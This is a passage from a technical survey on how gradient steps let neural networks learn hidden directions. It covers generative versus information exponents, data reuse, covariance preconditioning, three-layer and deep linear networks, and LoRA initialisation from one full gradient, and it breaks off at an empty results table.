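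One argument for the network is that the same gradient update works without a model of the labels. The best spectral methods depend on such a model, and using the wrong one can increase the number of samples they need. Kovačević and colleagues simulated a mixture in which each label was |u₁·x| with probability 0.6 and |u₂·x| otherwise, in 1,500 dimensions. With the transformation that is optimal for ordinary phase retrieval, the second eigenvector contained no signal until n exceeded 19d, whereas the transformation designed for the mixture lowered this threshold to below 7d.

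This reply is weaker against simple spectral methods, which don't need a detailed model either. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, 2026) study sums of functions g_k(u_k·x) whose weights fall like k^(−γ), where each g_k is even and has a quadratic part. They construct a spectral estimator that uses no knowledge of the functions or of γ, and prove that its error falls with the number of examples n at the best possible rate. The estimator recovers the directions one at a time, the i-th at about i^(2γ)d examples. With γ = 1, the tenth direction needs 100 times as much data as the first. Once the directions are recovered, training the output weights creates no further statistical bottleneck.

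The same estimator is also the limit of gradient descent on the first layer with a small learning rate and a suitably modified loss, so neither method needs a model. The network procedures also involve choices that depend on the target. In Algorithm 1, the user must decide whether to remove the linear part of the labels. For the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, the best stopping time depends on κ, and some targets need a different loss.

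The rediscovery claim is therefore largely right about the estimator, but it leaves out why theorists study the gradient step. People train networks with gradients, and theorists want to know what such training learns. The link with spectral methods gives a concrete answer for early training, and that answer can be tested on other data. Dandi and colleagues replaced the training of hidden layers with an explicit spectral procedure and compared it with layer-by-layer gradient descent at telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. For both fully connected and convolutional networks, the spectral version matched or beat gradient descent when data and training steps were limited. This supports the account of early training, though similar test errors alone don't show that the two methods learned the same features.

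## What can further steps learn that one step cannot?

When n is only a few times d, a single first-layer step fails to find u for the target H₃(u·x) = (u·x)³ − 3(u·x). This target has no linear part, so β, the average of y_i x_i, contains only sampling error. One step needs about d³ examples to find the cubic signal, which is nearly three trillion in 14,000 dimensions. In a simulation by Moniri and Hassani, a second step found u in 14,000 dimensions with 40,000 examples, but only when it reused the first step's examples.

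### How the second step adds directions

Moniri and Hassani extend the procedure of Ba and colleagues to two gradient steps, with n, d and m growing at the same rate. The output weights a_j stay at their random initial values, of size about 1/√m, during both steps. The step sizes are η₁ = m^α₁ and η₂ = m^α₂, with both exponents at least 0 and below 1/2.

After the first step, the weights of neuron j are approximately w_j⁰ + η₁μ₁a_jβ. Its input from training example i is therefore

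w_j⁰·x_i + η₁μ₁a_j p_i, with p_i = β·x_i.

The number p_i is the prediction that the linear estimator β makes for example i. The second gradient multiplies each x_i by its label and by the slope of the activation at this input. Averaged over the random part of the input, the slope is

c₁ + 2c₂(η₁μ₁a_j p_i) + 3c₃(η₁μ₁a_j p_i)² + …,

where c_q is the activation's Hermite coefficient of degree q. The second gradient is therefore a combination of the vectors

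v_q = (1/n) Σ y_i p_i^q x_i, for q = 0, 1, 2, …

The vector v₀ is a linear estimator, like β, and the others are new. Moniri and Hassani prove that the rest of the gradient is negligible in operator norm.

The term with v_q contributes a matrix of size about m^(α₂ − q(1/2 − α₁)) to the first layer. It remains visible beside the random initial weights as long as this exponent is not negative, so the second step adds up to

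⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋

new directions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4 the limit is two, and raising α₁ to 0.4 makes it four. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, there are no new directions, and two steps on the same data have the same effect as one step of size η₁ + η₂. A first step of constant size therefore gains nothing from a second step in this range, however large the second one is.

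### Why the same examples reveal u

A new direction is useful only if it has a component along u. Whether it does depends on p_i. When the second step reuses the data, example i has already contributed to β, so its prediction contains its own label:

p_i = (‖x_i‖²/n) y_i + (1/n) Σ_{l≠i} y_l (x_l·x_i).

The squared length of x_i is close to d, so the first term is about (d/n)y_i. The sum over the other examples behaves like an independent Gaussian variable G when the target has no linear part. Multiplying y_i by a power of p_i therefore produces higher powers of the label, even though the loss contains none.

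For the cubic target, write z for u·x and φ for d/n. The component of v₁ along u tends to

E[z H₃(z)(φH₃(z) + G)] = φE[z H₃(z)²] = 0.

The average is zero because z changes sign when z becomes −z, while H₃(z)² does not. For v₂, the average is

E[z H₃(z)(φH₃(z) + G)²] = φ²E[z H₃(z)³] = 324φ².

The terms with G vanish, and the even function z H₃(z)³ has average 324, so the cube of the label has a linear part in z even though the label itself does not.

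On fresh examples, p_i does not depend on the example's own label. It is independent noise, so for any step sizes in this range, every average reduces to a multiple of E[z H₃(z)], which is zero.

The simulation used 40,000 examples, 14,000 dimensions, 20,000 tanh neurons, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4. After the second step on reused data, the first-layer matrix had two spikes. The formula allows two new directions, v₁ and v₂, but v₁ drops out because tanh has c₂ = 0, which leaves β and v₂. The leading singular vector was β, which is pure noise here, and the second aligned with u. When Moniri and Hassani split the data between the steps, no singular vector aligned with u.

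Oddly, the component 324φ² shrinks as n grows with d fixed, because each label then contributes a smaller share of the prediction for its own example. The second step therefore uses a kind of overfitting, which is strongest when data are scarce relative to the dimension. Moniri and Hassani checked the formula with 6,000 examples and between 600 and 12,000 dimensions, averaging over 100 trials, and found good agreement.

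Their theorems cover Gaussian inputs, polynomial activations, and targets that are sums of functions of perpendicular projections. They use the correlation loss, which measures only how well the outputs correlate with the labels. With the squared loss, the second gradient would also contain the network's output after the first step. The theorems describe the weights, not the test error after retraining the head, and they leave open the case where either exponent equals 1/2.

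The restriction on fresh data also depends on the additive form of the target. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂, the first step finds u₁, so with enough data p_i is close to x₁. The average of y p x₂ is then E[x₁²x₂²] = 1, which suggests a second step could find u₂ even with fresh data.

Having more directions also doesn't guarantee learning more of the hidden subspace. Swapping u₁ and u₂ leaves the target (u₁·x)³ + (u₂·x)³ unchanged, so the components of each v_q along u₁ and u₂ have the same limit. So within the hidden plane, a second step still moves the neurons only along u₁ + u₂.

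### The generative exponent

Training can transform the labels, so the generative exponent, which allows for any such transformation, measures difficulty better here than the information exponent. The generative exponent of H₃ is 1, because cubing the label creates a linear part. For an even function such as z² − 1, it is at least 2, because z and −z have the same label and so no function of the label can be correlated with z.

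No polynomial has a generative exponent above 2. A polynomial g is bounded on the interval from −1 to 1, so we can choose a threshold that is at least its largest absolute value there. The transformed label is 1 when |g(z)| exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 only when z² > 1, so its average product with z² − 1 is positive. The transformed label therefore has a quadratic part, whatever the degree of g. For H₃, a threshold of 2 selects exactly the inputs with |z| > 2.

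A target has a generative exponent above 2 only if, for essentially every value of the label, the average of z given the label is 0 and the average of z² given the label is 1. A small change to the function usually breaks these conditions. Defilippis and colleagues describe such targets as mostly fine-tuned and say that exponent 2 covers the vast majority of cases of interest among their hierarchical models. The exponent gives only the power of d in the number of examples needed, so a target that nearly meets both conditions can have exponent 2 and still need a very large multiple of d examples.

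### Training on each example once

Many small steps improve on one large step even without reusing data. In online training, each step uses one new example. Suppose the lowest degree in the target is k ≥ 3, and let ρ be the correlation between a neuron's unit weight vector and u. A step of size γ increases ρ by about γρ^(k−1) on average. The step also adds noise in d directions, which reduces ρ by about γ²dρ when the vector is rescaled to length one.

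At the start, ρ is about 1/√d. The signal outweighs the loss from rescaling only if γ is at most about d^(−k/2). Escaping from the random start then takes about

d^((k−2)/2)/γ = d^(k−1)

steps, and therefore the same number of examples. For H₃ this is d², compared with d³ for one large step. The gain comes from feedback: as the correlation grows, later examples produce a larger signal, whereas one large step evaluates every example at the random initial weights.

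Using each example twice changes the exponent itself. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* explains the mechanism with one neuron that starts at zero and takes two steps on the same example. The first step gives w = ησ′(0)y x. The second gradient contains

y σ′(w·x) x = y σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y) x.

If η is of order 1/d, the factor of ‖x‖² makes the argument of σ′ comparable to y, so σ′, the slope of the activation, transforms the label. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues had already used this effect in 2024 to show that two steps on the same batch can achieve weak recovery with order d examples for some targets with a high information exponent.

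The later paper turned this into a guarantee for the trained network. For any polynomial of one hidden direction, a network whose width is a power of log d reaches a vanishing test error with d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For other targets with generative exponent p, the number is the larger of d and d^(p−1). These results disproved a conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz that stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss needs at least d^(k/2) examples, the form of the correlational bound.

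The table shows the powers of d for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The values are for an activation with the Hermite coefficients that each method needs.

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | One large step | Each example once | Each example twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₂ | 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| H₃ | 3 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| H₄ | 4 | 2 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

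Using examples twice greatly lowers the power of d in the number of examples needed for H₃ and H₄. It does not lower the power for H₂, because online training already needs only about d log d examples.

The proof needs a transformation of the label that arises from the gradient, and the threshold used above does not obviously arise that way. The paper instead uses powers of the label, which come from a Taylor expansion of the activation. It gives each neuron its own polynomial activation to ensure that the right power appears with the right sign.

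An experiment in the same paper suggests that the effect does not depend on these special activations. A network of 1,024 ReLU neurons was trained on the target H₃ with the squared loss. After 16,384 gradient steps on one fixed dataset, the test error was small once n was roughly proportional to d. Online training with batches of eight did not reach even weak recovery with more than d² examples. The experiment supports the claim that reusing data helps, but not specifically the two-step mechanism, since the network was trained on each example thousands of times.

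### Learning the individual directions

Longer training can also use several Hermite degrees in turn. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) studies targets that sum the same function over r perpendicular hidden directions. The function has a quadratic part and a part of higher degree L. The quadratic part is the same in every direction of the hidden subspace, so it can draw neurons into the subspace but not toward any particular hidden direction.

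Once a neuron is inside the subspace, the degree-L part dominates its updates and makes its largest component grow fastest. A neuron that starts slightly more aligned with one hidden direction therefore ends up aligned mostly with that direction. Different neurons align with different directions, so the head only has to combine functions of one variable. A single step guided by the average Hessian stops before this happens and leaves the neurons spread out over the subspace.

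Online training needs about d r^(L−1) examples in total, up to logarithmic factors. Without the quadratic part, finding the directions would take about r d^(L−1). For L = 4, r = 100 and d = 10,000, these are about 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴ examples. An estimate based only on the lowest degree is therefore misleading, because it either covers only finding the subspace or, if one ignores the quadratic part, greatly overstates the number of examples needed to find the directions. The theorem assumes that the neurons use the same function as the target and that r is at least a power of log d.

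### How the learning rate decides between the two exponents

The best known bounds for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, still depended on the information exponent. This is puzzling if repeated data are enough to escape that exponent, because gradient flow on a full dataset reuses all the data at every step. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, point to the learning rate as the missing factor.

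They analyse an algorithm that takes two steps on each new example, the first of size η and the second of size γ. In the combined update, the term with the i-th power of the label carries a factor of (ηd)^(i−1). If η is far below 1/d, the transformed labels are present but too weak to matter. With γ chosen as large as the analysis allows, the number of examples needed for weak recovery is the smallest of

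(ηd)^(−2(i−1)) × d^(max(p_i − 1, 1)),

over the available powers i, where p_i is the information exponent of the target raised to the power i.

For H₃, the exponents of the first three powers are 3, 2 and 1. The square is enough to reach order d, up to logarithms, because online training with exponent 2 already achieves that order. The result is d² for η up to d^(−3/2) and d/(ηd)² for larger η, as the table shows for d = 10,000.

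| First step size η | ηd | Examples needed, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 100,000,000 |

Every row uses the same algorithm and data, so the step size alone determines which law training follows. The condition α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1/2 in Moniri and Hassani's result has a similar role. When the sum is below 1/2, the second step has the same effect as a larger first step.

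Tsiolis and colleagues also show that a step on the output weight can replace one of the first layer's two steps. In their alternating method, the output weight takes a step of size η, and the first layer then takes a step on the same example. The updated output weight is a + ηyσ(w·x), and the first-layer gradient multiplies it by y again, which produces y². For H₃, this method needs about d² examples when η is below 1/√d, and about d/η² above that value. A simulation with one neuron in 50 dimensions showed both regimes. Training the output weights can therefore help the first layer find features in a way that fixed output weights cannot.

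The bounds are necessary and sufficient for these algorithms, but they apply only to one hidden direction, polynomial activations and weight vectors rescaled to length one after every update. They also require the dominant term to have the right sign, which happens with constant probability when the activations are random. The analysis covers a fixed number of steps on each example, so it does not prove that the information exponent also limits gradient flow on a full dataset, where many tiny steps could build up an effect that two tiny steps cannot.

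### Directions that no fixed number of steps can find

For z² − 1, reusing a batch twice does not help, because no transformation of the label creates a linear part. The same problem can affect some directions of a target and not others. Montanari and Wang call a set of hidden directions hard if the input's average component along them is zero even given the label and the input's components along all the other hidden directions. They call the remaining directions easy.

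The direction u is easy for the target H₃(u·x) and hard for (u·x)² − 1. The symmetric target (u₁·x)³ + (u₂·x)³ has an easy direction, u₁ + u₂, and a hard one, u₁ − u₂. The direction u₁ − u₂ is hard because swapping u₁ and u₂ reverses the component along it and leaves everything else unchanged.

Montanari and Wang prove that when n is proportional to d, the correlation with a hard direction after any fixed number of gradient steps on the full dataset vanishes as d grows, however large the ratio n/d is. The initial correlation is about 1/√d, and near the starting point each step can multiply it by at most a roughly constant factor. The number of steps needed to reach a correlation that does not shrink with d therefore grows like log d.

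This requirement means that online training needs extra data, because each step uses new examples. In the quadratic case, it needs about d log d examples in total. Full-batch training can reuse the same dataset for all log d steps, so it might need only order d examples. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* shows that order d is enough, but only if the labels are bounded.

The paper studies one neuron whose activation is the same function that generates the noiseless labels. When that function is z² and training minimises the correlation loss over unit weight vectors, gradient flow is power iteration on the average of y_i x_i x_iᵀ. The largest label is about 2 log n, and its term in the average can dominate the leading eigenvector, as in other spectral estimates with uncapped labels. If n grows more slowly than d log d, the final correlation with u tends to zero, so using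 the whole dataset at every moment gives no advantage over using each example once.

Capping z² at a large constant M removes these extreme labels. Gradient flow then reaches weak recovery with n proportional to d. The proof uses a matrix A(w) that depends on the weights w, and shows that for every w its largest eigenvalue is close to 6 and its second largest is close to 2. Its leading eigenvector is always nearly parallel to u, and every other stationary point has a direction along which training can escape. For step sizes up to order 1/d, an existing lower bound shows that online training with the same capped function still needs about d log d examples.

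This argument does not bound the training time. For the squared loss, the paper also proves that gradient descent starting from a vector of length d^(−15) finds u exactly with n proportional to d, and that the error shrinks geometrically after about log d steps. In simulations with n = 10d, the time needed to reach a given correlation grew like log d.

The separation is modest. It is a factor of log d, which is about 14 when d is one million, and the constants in the theorem could easily be larger than that. The neuron is also given the shape of the target in advance. The paper leaves targets with a higher information exponent and targets with several hidden directions as open problems.

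### Sharp thresholds for hard directions

According to Montanari and Wang, full-batch training finds the hard directions in its second phase, when it follows negative curvature. They calculate the exact ratio n/d at which this becomes possible. Above that ratio, the matrix of second derivatives after a fixed number of steps has a separate negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector has a fixed correlation with the hard directions. Below it, none of the lowest eigenvectors contains information about those directions.

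For labels (u·x)², a single neuron and the Huber loss, the predicted threshold is about n = 6d with a GELU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and about n = 3.6d with a bounded activation that is quadratic near zero. In simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, with 60 runs per setting, almost certain failure changed to almost certain success close to the predicted thresholds.

The best spectral method needs only n = d/2 for weak recovery on this problem, so the GELU neuron needs 12 times as much data. Part of the reason is that the network, the loss and the early steps together determine each example's weight in the matrix of second derivatives, and these weights are not optimal. For the GELU neuron, the early steps raise the predicted threshold from 4.35d at initialization to 5.85d after ten steps. Starting the neuron from the optimal spectral estimate reduced the data needed about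 fivefold.

The same account explains grokking, a delay between fitting the training data and predicting well. In 5,000 dimensions, the GELU neuron first lowered its training loss while its test loss stayed high. With n = 5d it never found u. It found u after about 300 steps with n = 10d and after about 100 with n = 15d, and with n = 50d there was hardly any delay. Near the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is only slightly separated from the rest, so the neuron escapes slowly along its eigenvector.

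The threshold for the second derivatives is a theorem, under conditions that include smooth activations and a loss with bounded derivatives. It applies to one neuron, or to a large number of neurons that stays fixed while n and d grow. Montanari and Wang do not prove that training beyond a fixed number of steps follows the negative eigenvector and succeeds at the same threshold. They support this claim with a heuristic argument and the simulations. A proof would have to analyze about log d training steps on data that the weights already depend on.

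## Does the result hold for structured inputs, deeper networks and large models?

Nearly all the theorems so far assume Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction. Real inputs, such as photographs, rarely satisfy this assumption. A simple way to let the variance differ between directions is to keep the inputs Gaussian with mean zero but give them a general covariance matrix Σ, whose entries are the variances and covariances of the coordinates. The earlier results correspond to Σ = I.

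### The gradient estimates Σu instead of u

For these inputs, Stein's lemma becomes

E[x h(x)] = Σ E[∇h(x)].

If the target is g(u·x), the linear estimator β, which averages y_i x_i, tends to E[g′(u·x)]Σu. This limit points along the same line as u only if u is an eigenvector of Σ.

Suppose the input has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, so Σ = diag(4, 1), and u = (1, 1)/√2. Then Σu is a multiple of (4, 1), and its correlation with u is 5/√34, or about 0.857. The estimate is off by about 31 degrees. More data reduces the sampling error but does not change this angle.

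Algorithm 1 has the same problem, even though it removes the linear part of the labels. With a general Σ, the population gradient of a neuron lies in the plane spanned by Σu and Σw instead of u and w, so the useful part of every neuron's gradient points along Σu.

Predictions degrade less than one would expect from the angle, because the high-variance coordinate that the step overweights also contributes most of u·x. In the example, Σu·x and u·x have a correlation of 0.94. A head given only Σu·x can explain 89% of the variance of a linear target, 79% for a quadratic Hermite polynomial and 63% for a quartic one.

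A single direction of very high variance can turn the step further away from u. Let Σ = I + 100θθᵀ, where θ is a unit vector with u·θ = 0.1. Then Σu = u + 10θ, so the step points mostly along θ, the direction in which the inputs vary most, and its correlation with u is only 0.2.

### Correcting the direction

Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, extend the analysis of Ba and colleagues to a general Σ. They prove that the step still adds a rank-one matrix built from β. For a randomly chosen hidden direction, the correlation between β and that direction tends to

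c₁ tr(Σ)/d ÷ √((c² + noise variance) tr(Σ)/n + c₁² tr(Σ²)/d),

where c₁ is the average slope of the target, c² is its mean square and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With unlimited data this equals one only if Σ is a multiple of the identity.

They tested the formula in 200 dimensions with 6,000 examples, using the target z + (z² − 1)/√2 and noise of variance 1. Half the coordinates had variance 1 + ε and the other half 1 − ε. The table gives the formula's predictions.

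| ε | Correlation, unlimited data | Correlation, 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

For ε = 0.9, nearly all of the error comes from the covariance and very little from the limited sample.

The remedy is to multiply β by (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, where Σ̂ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the examples. This gives exactly the ridge regression estimate of the linear part. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues apply this matrix to the first-layer gradient and prove that the corrected direction's correlation with u tends to one as n/d grows and λ shrinks. In their simulations, the corrected direction stayed accurate as ε increased. The same multiplication would also return Algorithm 1's population gradient to the plane spanned by u and w.

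This correction is a simplified form of KFAC, an optimiser that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015. KFAC multiplies each layer's gradient matrix by a small matrix on each side, a technique known as layer-wise preconditioning. For a layer with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, these two matrices have about a million entries in total, while a full matrix of second derivatives would have ten billion.

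Other standard tools solve the problem less well. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues compared several optimisers over many steps on a linear network with 100 inputs and an eight-dimensional hidden subspace. Several fitted the training data, but KFAC came closest to the correct subspace and had the lowest loss on a new task. Batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from each batch, helped plain gradient descent fit the training data but did not help it find the subspace. If the rescaling turns x into Σ^(−1/2)x, the hidden direction becomes Σ^(1/2)u. The network then learns a direction that depends on the training covariance, which is a disadvantage when the new task's inputs have a different covariance.

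### When structure in the inputs helps

The pull towards high-variance directions helps if the target depends on those directions. Ghorbani and colleagues already showed this for kernel methods, where the features are fixed. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues study it for a trained first layer, with Σ proportional to I + κθθᵀ. They use gradient flow instead of a single step, so their results are about how input structure affects training more generally.

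Their first result is negative. They consider a ReLU neuron whose weight vector is kept at length one during training, and a target with information exponent s above 2. For moderate values of κ, the neuron's correlation with u never rises above about 1/√d, even if θ equals u and the training data are unlimited. The neuron's average squared output does not depend on its direction when the inputs are isotropic, but with a spike it grows as the neuron turns towards u. This growth raises the squared loss more than fitting the weak signal from the label lowers it.

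Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation removes the penalty, and the spike then helps. If θ = u, a random weight vector starts with a correlation of about 1/√d with u, but the correlation that matters for the signal is now about √(κ/d). For s = 4, d = 10,000 and κ = 1,000, the two values are 0.01 and about 0.32. The bound on the number of examples falls from d⁴, or 10¹⁶, to about 10¹³, and preconditioning with Σ̂⁻¹ reduces it to about 10⁷. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. For ReLU neurons, the theorem also requires about n² unlabelled inputs to estimate the covariance.

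The spike need not match u exactly, but the less closely it aligns, the stronger it must be. If u·θ = 0.1, for example, the bound improves only when κ is well above 10. With a weaker spike, the preconditioned bound stays at d^s, while the bound without preconditioning gets worse because the covariance is uneven.

Parities give a more extreme example. The inputs are vectors of d random signs, and the label is the product of k hidden coordinates, with k odd and at least 3. If the signs are independent, the average of y x_i is zero for every coordinate, so β contains no signal. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) changes the distribution so that half of the inputs remain uniform, but in the other half the hidden coordinates are either all +1 or all −1. Because k is odd, the label of an input in the second half equals the shared value of its hidden coordinates.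 The average of y x_i is then 1/2 for the hidden coordinates and zero for all others, so a single gradient is enough to identify them.

Daniely and Malach prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns these parities, while a linear method on fixed features would need its number of features or the size of its weights to grow exponentially with k. But the changed distribution makes the relevant coordinates easy to find, even without labels, because they are the only ones correlated with one another. The network's advantage over linear methods therefore comes from fitting the parity once its coordinates are found, rather than from any difficulty in finding them.

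### One step on a middle layer

The later layers of a deep network do not receive isotropic inputs, even if the first layer does. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank is close to d for a large sample of isotropic inputs in d dimensions, but at most about 3 for the outputs of a random ReLU layer, however wide the layer is. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they have a large mean, and the direction of that mean accounts for about a third of the sum of squared singular values. Davis and Drusvyatskiy also found stable ranks far below the maximum of 3,072 in a training run of a small language model.

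They use this measure to predict when optimisers such as Muon lower the loss faster than a plain gradient step. Muon makes the singular values of the update roughly equal. Their theorems compare decreases in the loss and do not cover whether the update finds a hidden direction.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) ask what one step on a middle layer can learn, in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*. Their first layer stays random and turns x into a vector of features φ(x). The middle layer starts at zero and takes one gradient step, after which training fits the output weights. The step gives each middle neuron a weight vector proportional to

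(1/n) Σ y_i φ(x_i).

This is the linear estimator again, with φ(x_i) in place of x_i. On a new input x, the neuron therefore receives a multiple of

(1/n) Σ y_i K(x_i, x), where K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

In a two-layer network, the corresponding quantity β·x is linear in x, but here it can be nonlinear. For Gaussian inputs and a wide random layer, averaging against K weakens the degree-k part of the target by a factor of about d^k, so the quadratic part dominates once the constant and linear parts are removed.

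Consider the function

q(x) = (x₁² + … + x_{d/2}² − x_{d/2+1}² − … − x_d²)/√(2d)

and the target q³. The target depends on every coordinate, so it has no small hidden subspace and Algorithm 1 can't reduce the dimension of the problem. But the quadratic part of q³ is close to 3q, and q³ has no constant or linear part. After one step with enough data, the middle neurons receive approximately a multiple of q(x), and the rest of the network only has to fit a cubic function of one variable.

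The theorem of Nichani and colleagues needs about d⁴ examples for functions of a quadratic feature like this. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) reduced the number to about d² in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*. A kernel method needs about d⁶ for q³, because q³ has degree six. For d = 100, these counts are 10⁸, 10⁴ and 10¹², ignoring constants.

Whether the step finds the feature q still depends on the outer function. The target q² − 1 has no quadratic part proportional to q, so the step does not find q. Similarly, a two-layer network that uses only the linear signal does not find u·x when the target is (u·x)² − 1.

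### When one step helps a deep linear network

In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) combine depth with structured inputs. Their network has no nonlinear activation, so its output is a linear function of x, but training is still not convex because the layers' weights are multiplied together. They take one gradient step on all the layers at once, in the infinite-width limit with mean-field scaling.

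Before the step, the kernel of every layer is x·x′/d. After it, the kernel of layer ℓ is

(x·x′ + k_ℓ(β·x)(β·x′))/d, with k_ℓ = η²(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²)/d.

The step therefore stretches the inputs along β, as it does in a two-layer network. The sum of squares is 1 for the first layer, 14 for the third and 385 for the tenth, so the same step size has a much larger effect on deeper layers. A shallow layer needs η of order √d for a substantial effect, while a layer at a depth of order d^(1/3) needs only a constant step size.

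Bhandarkar and Hanin then fit a kernel ridge regression with the new kernel. The new predictor is the old ridge predictor multiplied by a number c ≥ 1, which depends on the data and the ridge penalty. Ridge regression shrinks predictions towards zero, and the gradient step partly reverses this shrinkage. For small penalties, this reduces the predictor's bias but makes it more sensitive to noise. Without a ridge penalty, c = 1, so the step doesn't change the predictor.

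To find out when the multiplication lowers the test error, they use inputs with covariance I + γvvᵀ and a noisy linear target. The spike strength γ is the extra variance along v, ρ is the correlation between v and the target's direction, and ς² is the variance of the label noise. With fewer examples than dimensions and ψ = n/d, they prove that one step can beat the best ordinary ridge regression if

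(1 + γψ)²/(γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/ς² < (1 + γψ)³/(γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³).

The table evaluates this condition for n = d/2. The last column gives the smallest alignment that satisfies it when ς = 0.5.

| Spike strength γ | Lower limit for ρ²/ς² | Upper limit | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 13.5 | none |
| 3 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 105 | 0.51 |

A stronger spike lowers the alignment needed, but only down to a limit that depends on n/d and the noise. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so one gradient step may also help when it isn't met. But if γ = 0 or ρ = 0, no step size improves on a well-chosen ridge penalty.

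Network width can explain why that result appears to conflict with the theorem of Ba and colleagues, in which one step lowers the test error for isotropic inputs. The improvement in their theorem tends to zero as the network becomes very wide, and Bhandarkar and Hanin assume infinite width. A linear target also has no nonlinear part for a large step to fit.

In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 500 examples, the test errors followed the formulas. For large γ and ρ, the one-step predictor had the lowest error, and its best ridge penalty was larger than the ordinary predictor's. All the data were synthetic. It is also easy to get the improvement without a network, by fitting an ordinary ridge regression and choosing the multiplier c on held-out data. Depth and step size both affect the test error only through k_ℓ, so a larger step size can produce the same effect as added depth.

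### One full gradient of a language model

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task by continuing to train its weights. Since a large model has billions of weights, Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in 2022. It keeps each d × k weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction AB, where A is d × r and B is r × k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

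LoRA normally starts with A random and B equal to zero. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, use the first gradient to choose a better start. They compute the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to the whole of W, and call its negative G. They take the r largest singular values of G and their singular vectors, and set A and B so that AB is a multiple of the best rank-r approximation to G. They published a later version at the ICML conference as *LoRA-One* (2025). The algorithm and figures below come from the original preprint.

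The theory begins with a linear model. The pretrained model outputs Wᵀx, and the correct output for the new task is (W + Δ)ᵀx, where Δ is an unknown matrix of low rank. There is no label noise, so the error on each example is Δᵀx, and

G = (1/N) Σ x_i x_iᵀΔ = Σ̂Δ

for N examples. If the inputs are isotropic and N is large enough, Σ̂ is close to the identity and G is close to Δ. The one-step recovery result makes this precise: with high probability, the error of AB is at most half the smallest non-zero singular value of Δ, measured in operator norm. The required accuracy of Σ̂ depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of Δ.

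In the two-layer procedure of Ba and colleagues, the network has one output and every neuron receives the same β. Here each of the k outputs has its own linear estimator, and together these estimators span the subspace of Δ. One linear step can therefore recover several directions at once.

Zhang, Liu and Chen also prove that training from this start converges quickly to Δ. Preconditioning the updates with the inverses of BBᵀ and AᵀA makes the speed independent of κ. They extend the result to a single ReLU layer with Gaussian inputs. This extension assumes that r equals the rank of Δ, that W has perpendicular columns of length one, and that Δ is perpendicular to those columns and has a largest singular value of at most about 0.21. Leaving the slope of the ReLU out of the gradient removes the assumptions on W and on the size of Δ.

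The first experiments fine-tuned T5-base, a language model from 2020, on five language tasks. The table gives accuracies in percent, with r = 8 for all adapter methods. LoRA-GA, an earlier method, also uses the first gradient but selects its singular vectors differently.

| Task | Pretrained | One full step | LoRA | LoRA-GA | LoRA-One | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0 | 0 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
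| SST-2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| CoLA | 59.0 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| QNLI | 49.3 | 69.1 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| MRPC | 63.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 84.6 |

Zhang, Liu and Chen cite the second column as support for their claim that one full gradient is enough, since one step roughly matches or beats a fully trained LoRA adapter on CoLA and MRPC. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 279 of the 408 pairs in its standard validation set are. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that always answered yes would score 68.4%, the same as both methods. On QNLI and MNLI, one step scores far below a trained adapter. The full LoRA-One method does much better, and its largest gains over LoRA are on the two smallest datasets, CoLA and MRPC.

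They also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, on 100,000 examples each of mathematics and programming. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
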